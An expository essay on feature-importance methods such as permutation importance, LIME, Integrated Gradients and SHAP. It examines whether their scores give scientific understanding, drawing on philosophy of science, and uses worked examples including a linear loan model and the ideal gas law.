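# When feature-importance scores fail to explain

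## What an importance score measures and what understanding asks for

Feature-importance methods score or rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much each contributes to the model's output. Researchers use them in neuroscience, economics, medicine, physics and the earth sciences. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) observe that these researchers usually want insight into whatever the model predicts, not just a description of the model. Whether a chart of the five most important features answers the question "why?" depends on what its bars measure, and on whether everything left off the chart hardly matters once the listed features are fixed.

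A predictive model is a function that takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns another number, the output. A feature might be an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel or the presence of a word. The output might be a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the known outcomes in a set of past cases. A large neural network has too many of these internal numbers for anyone to read. Importance scores, often called attributions, condense them into one number per feature.

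### Five ways to score a feature

Permutation importance requires only a model and some data with known outcomes. To measure how much a loan model relies on income, you shuffle the income column in a table of past loans so that each applicant has another applicant's income, then run the model again and see how much worse its predictions get. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it for any model as the expected error with the feature scrambled divided by the expected error without scrambling. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it leaves the error unchanged.

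The plain gradient is the rate at which the output for a single case changes when one feature moves very slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens and colleagues proposed it as an explanation of single decisions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the obvious measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function.

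A gradient-based importance score describes how the model behaves close to the input, and that range may be very small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature model whose output rises in step with the feature from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the feature goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and the feature must be responsible because it is the only one. Yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero.

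LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers a somewhat wider neighbourhood and does not need access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a text classifier, it runs as follows:

1. Delete random subsets of words from the document, several thousand times over, and record the model's output for each damaged copy.
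2. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original.
3. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many words it may use.
4. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the scores.

For images, the procedure greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways it can fail. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input being explained, no linear fit will describe it well. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches will convey that.

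Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs the plain gradient by adding up gradients along a whole route instead of taking one at the end. The route is the straight line from a baseline, meaning a reference input, to the case that needs explaining:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the case, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The score for feature $i$ is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature travelled. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. With several features, the scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is additivity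 to the total, which the literature calls completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that a few axioms single out their method. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out among a class of attribution methods.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a team should divide its joint winnings among its members. His answer was to let the members join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP the members are features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature "joins" when its value becomes known; until then, the method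 averages over the values it might have had. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group of them that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With no features known, $v$ is the model's average output, and with all of them known it is the actual output, so the scores sum to the difference between the two.

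Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises its contribution. The proof holds for a given $v$, but people define $v$ in more than one way. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which becomes impractical at around 20 features, so most SHAP software estimates the values from samples or uses the structure of particular model types.

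### Compared with what, and for whom

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both measure a feature's contribution against a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. But a model rarely has a built-in notion of absence, so somebody has to choose one. Common choices are a black image, an input of all zeros, the average of the data, or a sample of real cases that the method averages over.

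The choice of baseline can change a feature's importance score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the model $x_1 \times x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. Against a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but they explain the prediction relative to different starting points, so a chart that omits the baseline leaves out what the scores are comparing the prediction with.

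Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

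Permutation importance is a global score, which describes the model's behaviour across a whole set of cases. The other four methods are local and describe a single prediction, though analysts often combine many local scores into a global chart. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal overall and not at all for a particular prediction, or the reverse.

### A loan model worked by hand

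Importance scores sometimes explain a decision completely. Suppose a bank computes a credit score as 300 + 4 × income − 5 × debt + 10 × years in the current job, with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and lends to anyone who reaches 500. The average applicant scores 450. One applicant scores 460, and the bank turns her down.

| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | This applicant | Shapley value |
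|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | +4 | 50 | 60 | +40 |
| Debt (thousands) | −5 | 20 | 32 | −60 |
| Years in current job | +10 | 5 | 8 | +30 |

The values in the last column come from revealing her features one at a time, starting from an expected output of 450 when nothing about her is known. Income raises the expected output from 450 to 490 when it comes first, from 390 to 430 after debt alone, from 480 to 520 after years in the job alone, and from 420 to 460 when it comes last. The gain is 40 in every order, so the average is 40. Debt and years in the job also have the same effect in every order, −60 and +30. The three values sum to +10, the difference between her output of 460 and the average of 450.

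In a linear model, the order in which features are added doesn't affect their Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee show that each feature's value is its weight times its distance from the average. We can therefore recover the model by dividing each Shapley value by that distance to get the feature's weight. The applicant's debt is 12 thousand above average and lowers her score by 60 points, so each thousand of debt lowers it by 5. She needs 40 more points, which she could get by owing 8 thousand less, or by owing 4 thousand less and earning 5 thousand more, because the effects add up. The same arithmetic gives the next applicant's score.

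Here the scores explain the output about as well as anything could, but only if the reader knows the averages and knows that the model is linear, and if the applicant differs from the average on every feature. Had she earned exactly the average of 50 thousand, income would have scored zero, and she might have concluded that a raise would not help. A ranking alone (debt, then income, then years) would not have been enough for any of the calculations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly; their theorems concern richer models.

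### What understanding asks for

The loan scores were useful because they let the applicant work out what would happen if something were different. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, argues that explanations in general do this. On his account, an explanation answers a range of "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would change if the conditions changed, as well as showing that the outcome was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates the point with the electric field around a charged wire. The wire's charge and shape belong in the explanation because altering them would alter the field, but its colour does not.

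Woodward ties these questions to interventions, which are changes to one factor that affect the outcome only through that factor. He also allows that an explanation may hold only over a limited range. Hooke's law, for example, correctly predicts how hard a spring pulls back at a given extension until someone stretches the spring too far. Being local in this way is not a flaw in an importance score, as long as its user knows roughly where the range ends.

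Many what-if questions involve more than one change, so answering them requires knowing how the factors combine. A list of scores is least informative about this. For example, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature scores ½ for both the product $x_1 \times x_2$ and the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Yet setting one feature to zero reduces the product from 1 to 0 and the average from 1 to ½.

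Michael Strevens explains an event by starting with every physical influence on it and removing whatever the event would have happened without. The exact path of a rock affects how a window shatters but not whether it does, so an explanation of why the window broke can leave the path out. The influences that remain are the difference-makers. Strevens' account is the natural defence of a short list of features, but it defends the list only if the omitted details make no difference to what one is explaining.

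In *Scientific understanding* (2015), Henk de Regt describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. He holds that the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, not that it be true. One of his tests is whether scientists can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Intelligibility in this sense varies with the audience. De Regt and Dieks say in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that it depends on context and can change over time.

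These philosophers disagree on much, including whether a false theory can give understanding, but Woodward's and de Regt's accounts lead to much the same practical demand. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if one thing, or several things together, were different, even in cases they haven't seen before. That is a reasonable and ordinary standard for importance scores, since it is what the rejected applicant wants to know.

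### The model and the phenomenon

"What if her income were higher?" can be a question about the model or about the phenomenon, the part of the world that the model was built to predict. Anyone with access to the model can enter 70 in the income field and see what it outputs. But no number of such tests can settle whether she would be more likely to repay if she earned more.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could act on this discovery about the model, but it didn't explain how atheists and Christians write.

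Oh and Jin distinguish understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model, and they pair this distinction with two separate checks. They check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what actually happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model.

In practice, people often confuse what an importance score measures with what they want to understand. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, imagine a data scientist who has an accurate model of daily bicycle rentals and wants to learn what rentals depend on. She tries permutation importance, then a method that retrains the model without the feature being scored. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders. To choose between them, she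 must first decide what she wants to know. A feature can carry information about rentals on its own and still add nothing to what the other features supply, and Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score measures both.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly reports what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights would show them which answers to trust, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a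 matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the model always loses some information, so a strict yes-or-no standard would fail every method and be uninformative.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a checkable definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered the kind of altered input that those interventions produce. The loan scores meet the first condition exactly. Replacing the applicant's income with the average lowers the output by 40, which is her score for income. The product model's scores do not predict the effect of removing a feature. Each feature scores ½, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1. The scores are calculated correctly, but the Shapley value averages a contribution of 0, when the feature is added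 first, with a contribution of 1, when it is added second, and removing a feature from the actual input has only the second effect. Calling a score faithful therefore means little unless we specify which changes it is supposed to predict.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often importance scores meet the what-if standard, and each has different limits. Philosophical argument can show whether a conclusion would follow from perfect scores, but not how good actual scores are. A mathematical proof covers a whole class of models, which may include many that nobody would ever train, so a proof that a method can fail doesn't show how often it fails in practice. Tests on systems with known workings can measure the failures because the experimenter knows the right answer, though such systems tend to be simpler than the ones people need help understanding.

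None of this shows whether a reader learns anything. Testing that requires experiments on people, such as forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. Even these experiments can mislead, because a false explanation can help people do better at a task, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of punctuation marks. The record of research practice is the messiest evidence, because scientists who use importance scores also use everything else they know. But only that record can show whether scores have led anyone to a finding about the world that an independent experiment then confirmed.

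## When omitted details can safely be ignored, and when they cannot

A short list of factors can explain an outcome well while leaving out almost everything that influences it. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant:

$$PV = nRT$$

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, and the ideal gas law leaves out these details. The law is also false, because it treats molecules as if they never attracted or repelled one another. Doyle, Egan and colleagues call its interpretation arguably the front line of the philosophical debate over whether understanding requires truth.

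### Why the gas law works, and where it stops working

Real molecules attract each other at short range and repel when they nearly touch. Both forces fade quickly with distance, and at atmospheric pressure the typical gap between neighbours is about ten times the width of a molecule, so very few molecules are close enough at any moment for the forces to affect the pressure much.

The virial expansion shows how much they do affect it. It starts from the ideal gas law and adds a series of corrections:

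$$\frac{PV_m}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B(T)}{V_m} + \frac{C(T)}{V_m^2} + \cdots$$

Here $V_m$ is the volume one mole occupies. The coefficient $B$ reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ reflects interactions among three, and so on. If molecules did not interact, every correction would be zero. Even though they do, the corrections shrink towards zero as the gas thins out and $V_m$ grows. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, stresses that physicists can derive the expansion from statistical mechanics to any desired accuracy. They can therefore show that the interactions hardly matter at low pressure, rather than assuming it.

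Carbon dioxide at 40 °C is a good test because its molecules attract each other fairly strongly. Its $B$ is about −110 cubic centimetres per mole.

| Pressure | Density by the ideal gas law (kg/m³) | Actual density (kg/m³) | $PV_m/RT$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | 1.69 | 1.70 | 0.996 |
| 10 bar | 16.9 | 17.7 | 0.96 |
| 100 bar | 169 | 629 | 0.27 |

At 1 bar the error is less than half a percent, but at 100 bar the gas is almost four times as dense as the law predicts. The first correction is then about −1.6, larger in magnitude than the 1 it adjusts, and later terms have to cancel about half of it. Physicists use other equations under these conditions, such as van der Waals's, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them.

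### Difference-makers and minimal models

Strevens' account of difference-makers explains why the law succeeds at low pressure despite being false. On his minimalist view of idealization, as Sullivan sets it out, a good explanation may distort any factor that is not a difference-maker. The distortion is even useful, because setting the interactions to zero makes it obvious that they don't matter, which would be harder to see in a more accurate equation. Strevens calls the distorted factors "explanatory irrelevancies" in a passage that Collin Rice quotes in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*.

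Which factors are irrelevant depends on what one wants to explain. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber that credits the point to Strevens, notes that gas molecules collide constantly, but leaving out the collisions makes no difference to pressure times volume. Anyone who wants to know how fast a gas will spread from an open container, however, needs to include them. The number of things an explanation omits is therefore a poor guide to how much the omissions matter.

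In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) also ask why the details don't matter. They are interested in models that have very little in common with the systems they explain. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, whom Woodward (2018) quotes in *Explanatory autonomy*, describe a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow although it omits most of what the fluid's constituents do. For Batterman and Rice, such a model explains because there is an account of why many different systems show the same large-scale behaviour. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave alike despite perhaps drastic physical differences.

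Knowing why a detail can be ignored also helps in judging when it will start to matter. Details of gas molecules can be ignored because the molecules are far apart, so a physicist can foresee that predictions that omit them will become less accurate as the gas is compressed. A long record of accurate predictions at 1 bar would not show this.

### Woodward's definition

Woodward gives the condition its most exact form. Take an outcome $E$, a small set of variables $X$ and a much larger set $Y$. The variables in $Y$ are conditionally irrelevant to $E$, given $X$, when

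1. changing $X$ can change $E$;
2. changing $Y$ can also change $E$, if nothing holds $X$ fixed;
3. once an intervention has fixed $X$, no further intervention on $Y$ that is compatible with that value of $X$ changes $E$.

For a gas in a sealed container, $X$ could be the temperature and volume, $Y$ the positions and velocities of all the molecules, and $E$ the pressure. The velocities affect the pressure, but once the temperature and volume are fixed, changing the positions and velocities of individual molecules makes almost no further difference.

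The third clause concerns interventions, so patterns in past data are not enough to establish it. It must also hold for every permitted change to $Y$, including changes to many of its variables at once.

The temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules, so it already accounts for their influence. A list of important features doesn't necessarily summarize the features it omits, since an applicant's income, for example, doesn't account for her debt. A feature left off a chart may be safe to ignore because the listed features account for its influence or because its influence is small. In the second case, ignoring it is safe only while its influence stays small.

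Wentworth (2021) gives a popular statement of the same idea in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He imagines early scientists trying to find out what determines the speed of a sled. Billions of things might matter, from the angle of the slope to the motions of the planets. The scientists discover that if they control a dozen variables, the sled reaches the same speed every time. They still don't know its speed on other hills, but they have learned that the planets are irrelevant once those dozen variables are fixed. Anything else can affect the speed only by changing one of those variables. Wentworth calls it a remarkable empirical finding that, across many fields, controlling a small set of variables is usually enough.

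### Approximate irrelevance

Exact irrelevance is rare, and Woodward admits that even the gas example is not quite a case of it. He allows two weaker versions, in which the omitted variables either matter only at a few exceptional values or are irrelevant across a large range that includes their most likely values.

Franklin and Robertson (2024), in *Emerging into the rainforest*, express the weaker condition in probabilities. They want to decide which of the things that biology and chemistry describe count as real, but their condition applies equally well to explanations. A fact $B$ "screens off" the details $D$ from an outcome $A$ when $D$ on its own affects the probability of $A$, but

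$$P(A \mid B \text{ and } D) \approx P(A \mid B)$$

In their example, $A$ is the boiling of a kettle, $B$ is the water's temperature and $D$ is the exact motion of its molecules. Someone who knows the water is at 100 °C can predict whether it will boil almost as well as someone who also knows how the molecules are moving.

The approximation sign can mean that the omitted details shift every outcome slightly, or that they leave nearly every outcome alone and completely change a few. Franklin and Robertson mostly have rare exceptions in mind, such as the extremely unusual arrangements of molecules that would keep a gas from settling into equilibrium. Wentworth allows for both. He reasons that if the scientists can predict the sled's speed to within 1% on 99% of its runs, then other variables can have a larger effect only on the remaining 1%. The distinction matters to anyone who uses a short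 list to decide about one person, since that person may be one of the exceptions.

Approximate irrelevance is still a real test, because some summaries fail it. Franklin and Robertson's example is total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Even when the total is fixed, it still matters whether the cholesterol is high-density or low-density. Requiring exact irrelevance would reject too much. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, says he knows of no exact version of the account that would cover gases or even bouncy balls.

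### Many small factors moving together

Approximate irrelevance can break down in several ways, and arithmetic is enough to show the first. Suppose that

$$y = 10a + 0.5\,(b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_{100})$$

where every variable is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Flipping $a$ changes $y$ by 20, and flipping one of the $b$'s changes it by 1, so each $b$ has a twentieth of $a$'s effect. A chart of the top five features would show one long bar and four very short ones.

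That chart is a good summary if the $b$'s are independent of one another, but not if they always move together. The variance of $y$, a measure of how spread out its values are, includes 10² = 100 from $a$. If the $b$'s are independent, they mostly cancel out and add only 100 × 0.5² = 25. Then $a$ accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance, and $y$ has the same sign as $a$ about 97% of the time. If the $b$'s always move together, they act like a single variable worth +50 or −50, with a variance of 2,500. Then $a$ accounts for 100/2,600, or about 4%, of the variance, and the sign of $y$ depends entirely on the $b$'s.

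It doesn't take perfect coordination to spoil the summary. If every pair of $b$'s has correlation $\rho$, their combined variance is $25 + 2475\rho$.

| Correlation between any two $b$'s | Variance from the $b$'s | Share of variance due to $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 273 | 27% |
| 1 | 2,500 | 4% |

Chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03 between two unrelated variables in a sample of 1,000 cases. Nobody checking the $b$'s pair by pair would notice a correlation that small, but it is enough to cut $a$'s share to a half.

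The usual importance scores are the same whether the $b$'s are independent or move in lockstep. The Shapley value is +10 or −10 for $a$ and +0.5 or −0.5 for each $b$. For a model that computes $y$ perfectly, shuffling $a$ raises the average squared error by 200, and shuffling a single $b$ raises it by 0.5. The sizes of the $b$'s Shapley values add up to 50 whether or not the values cancel. Only changing the $b$'s as a group reveals the difference. Shuffling them as a block, so that each case receives another case's whole set of $b$'s, raises the error by 50 if they are independent and by 5,000 if they move together.

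A Dutch pollution model, which Sullivan contrasts with the ideal gas law, had a similar problem. To save computation, the national health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. Even if the road deposits beyond 5 kilometres were thin at any one place, leaving them out always understated the roads' contribution. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

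### A switch that almost never moves

Omitting a single factor can do as much harm if that factor controls the effect of a listed one. Let $y = a \times s$, where $a$ is +1 or −1 with equal chance and $s$ is +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000. Someone who doesn't know about $s$ and predicts that $y$ equals $a$ will be right 99.9% of the time. Shuffling $a$ raises the average squared error by 2, while shuffling $s$ raises it by only 0.008, so a ranking puts $s$ far below $a$ and a short chart would probably omit it.

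When $s$ does change to −1, raising $a$ lowers $y$, so the chart gives the wrong direction for the what-if question it seemed to answer best. Local scores can reveal this after the fact. When $a$ is 1 and $s$ is −1, for example, the Shapley value assigns nearly the whole output of −1 to $s$. But if $s$ was +1 in all of the training data, a model could have fitted the data perfectly by learning $y = a$, and no score computed from that model could reveal how $s$ affects $y$ in the world.

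In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) imagines a gene that protects its carriers against the cancers that smoking causes. "Smoking causes cancer" would remain a good generalization for everyone else, but whether smoking could cause cancer in a particular smoker would depend on whether that person had the gene.

Switches also make it doubtful that credit can be divided at all. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice criticizes the common assumption that, in idealized models, the contributions of the relevant features can be isolated from those of the irrelevant ones. If $y = a \times s$, no part of $y$ belongs to $a$ alone, yet importance methods still assign each factor its own score.

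### Sensitive dependence, backup causes and new conditions

Some systems magnify small differences. If every step doubles the gap between two nearly identical starting points, a gap of one part in a million reaches full size in 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A list of the variables with the largest immediate effects might be useful for the first few steps but useless by the twentieth. Researchers have tested importance scores on Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection that is sensitive in this way.

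Goldenfeld and Kadanoff use the phrase "model chaos" for a world in which microscopic details matter to everything. In such a world, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Woodward takes their point to be that short explanations exist because of what nature is like, so needing one doesn't guarantee that it exists. Sometimes it helps to explain something less specific. Wentworth notes that nobody can predict a single die roll, but that the distribution of a few thousand rolls is very predictable, and whatever influences the individual rolls is irrelevant to it.

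Backup causes can also hide importance. If a hospital has two generators and either one can keep the lights on, switching them off one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Similarly, if a model outputs 1 when any of 20 features is present, and all 20 are present, removing up to 19 of them changes nothing, but removing all 20 changes the output to 0. Shapley values do give the features some credit, because whichever is added first changes the output from 0 to 1, but they split that credit equally, so each feature gets only 0.05. A chart with a cut-off at 0.1 would omit all of them. Woodward's definition avoids this mistake because it allows variables to be omitted only if no combination of changes to them makes a difference.

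The short list of factors failed for the gas at 100 bar because the conditions had changed, and any short list can fail this way. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at only about 70 °C at the top of Everest, and a cook who had never left the coast would have no reason to list air pressure as a relevant factor. Wentworth raises the same problem for his sled. If every experiment took place at ordinary air pressure, the scientists would predict the speed perfectly and wrongly conclude that pressure is irrelevant. He replies that a variable that stays constant in every laboratory probably stays constant outside too, so the results will generally work in practice. This is a fair answer for sleds but a weaker one for a predictive model that its owners take from one hospital or country to another, because they are deliberately changing conditions that used to be constant.

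### How close is close enough

"Approximately irrelevant" means little unless we specify how large an error is acceptable and for what purpose. In the example with 100 independent $b$'s, someone who knows only $a$ can predict the sign of $y$ 97% of the time, but can predict its value to within 2 units only 38% of the time. A list containing only $a$ is therefore good enough for predicting the sign but bad for predicting the value. A critic might conclude that whether the omitted details matter is subjective.

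Robertson accepts that how much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for the path of a football or a trip to the moon but not for GPS. "Smoking causes cancer" is precise enough for public health policy but perhaps not for treating a particular patient. She says people can often exclude the known exceptions by stating conditions, as when they say that water boils at 100 °C at normal pressure. She adds that further details can be completely irrelevant even when the outcome can't be predicted with certainty. If 15% of smokers with a certain profile develop cancer, and which of them do is truly random, no further detail about them would change their 15% risk.

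Woodward similarly concedes that what we gain and lose by including a small factor may help to decide whether it is worth including, but holds that how small the factor is depends on the world. This seems to me the right answer to the critic, provided the tolerance and the range are stated first. Whether a given list meets them is then a matter of fact, but a chart that comes with neither can't be checked.

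Some purposes don't require screening off. A reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay pointed out that most medical research tests whether one treatment helps with one condition. Many other factors affect the condition, but a doctor can use the result without knowing them all.

When the purpose requires a nearly complete account, the tolerance may need to be very strict. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong discussion about reverse-engineering language models, one participant estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a crude baseline of word frequencies, would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2% could contain whatever made GPT-4 different. Wentworth agreed in a comment that screening off needs high precision and thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard. Another participant doubted that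 anything close to 99% was necessary, and argued that GPT-4's advantage came from a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 went wrong. If so, an average over all cases is a poor way to set the tolerance, for the same reason that 99.9% accuracy was a poor guide to the importance of $s$.

A commenter in the same discussion raised the more practical difficulty that existing methods had to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99%. Better methods might find a shorter account. But if every account that meets the tolerance is long, no ranking of features can produce a short list that explains the model to that standard.

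## Whether importance scores are a legitimate simplification of a model

A chart of the five most important features replaces a large model's millions of internal numbers with five bars. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks such a replacement has to be false. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She is criticizing the practice of building a second, simpler model to imitate a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the imitation matched the original on every input, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it explains the other 10% incorrectly, and Rudin concludes that users who can't tell which 10% can't trust any of the explanations.

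Rudin argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions and lead a judge to believe, wrongly, that the model predicted an arrest because the person is black. Rudin suspects that the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" and would replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models that people can read. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest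 as accurately as COMPAS.

The claim that explanations must be wrong fits LIME well, because LIME builds an imitation of the model, but it fits other scores less well. "Shuffling income doubles this model's error" can be exactly true without being a copy of the model, and so can a correctly calculated Shapley value. The objection to scores like these has to be that they leave out too much. Rudin also makes this objection, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network relies on but don't show how it uses them. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph look essentially the same.

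### Approximations and the people who receive them

Scientists use false models all the time, so being false doesn't by itself make importance scores illegitimate. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares importance methods with Newtonian physics, another approximation that holds only over a limited range. It borrows from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those that match the real system, those that don't, and those nobody has checked yet. An engineer who uses Newton's laws knows roughly which properties are which, but someone who receives a LIME chart with a loan refusal does not. According to the paper, the chart may well mislead that person even if it would help an expert. The paper also observes that researchers in the field generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they hold.

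One of their examples shows how little a single number per feature can express. You believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you learn it has three wings, you assume it lost one. If it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. It makes little sense to ask whether your belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both. The choice of baseline can also make the scores misleading. Comparing a photograph with a plain grey image makes its grey pixels look irrelevant, and comparing it with a blurred copy makes the network seem to ignore colour.

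### The defence from idealization

Critics have put the objection more harshly than Rudin. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that after-the-fact explanations are "fool's gold" and leave people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument with three premises:

1. The explaining model computes a different function from the black box.
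2. It doesn't always give the same output as the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts that importance scores have the two defects but denies that these rule out understanding, because respected scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law has both, yet students who learn it come to understand something about gases.

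He then argues that LIME's distortions serve the same purposes as good idealizations. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, unlike a complete description of a neural network. They also show what doesn't matter. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except the cat's face, a viewer can see that the background made no important difference to the label. Developers can use this to catch mistakes, as when LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

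The last benefit of simplification that Fleisher describes is a focus on one causal pattern among many. His example is vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for bats that haven't fed. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve with a game in which cooperation benefits the players over repeated encounters. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect how traits spread, but the modellers leave them out because they would obscure the long-run benefit of sharing. Similarly, LIME leaves out the effects of enormous changes in a loan applicant's circumstances and focuses on small changes, which Fleisher thinks are more useful to her.

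He counts these benefits in favour of an idealized model only if it also predicts well, since anyone can invent a simple model that is obviously wrong. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree, that people can deliberately fool some methods, and that successful uses may be rare at present. But he concludes that nothing in principle prevents importance methods from giving understanding.

LIME fits its linear model to the black box's own outputs, so when the two agree near a given input, the agreement is no accident. This is enough to defeat the most extreme version of the objection to post-hoc explanations, that they match the system's reasoning only by chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) includes this claim when it sets out the case against such explanations.

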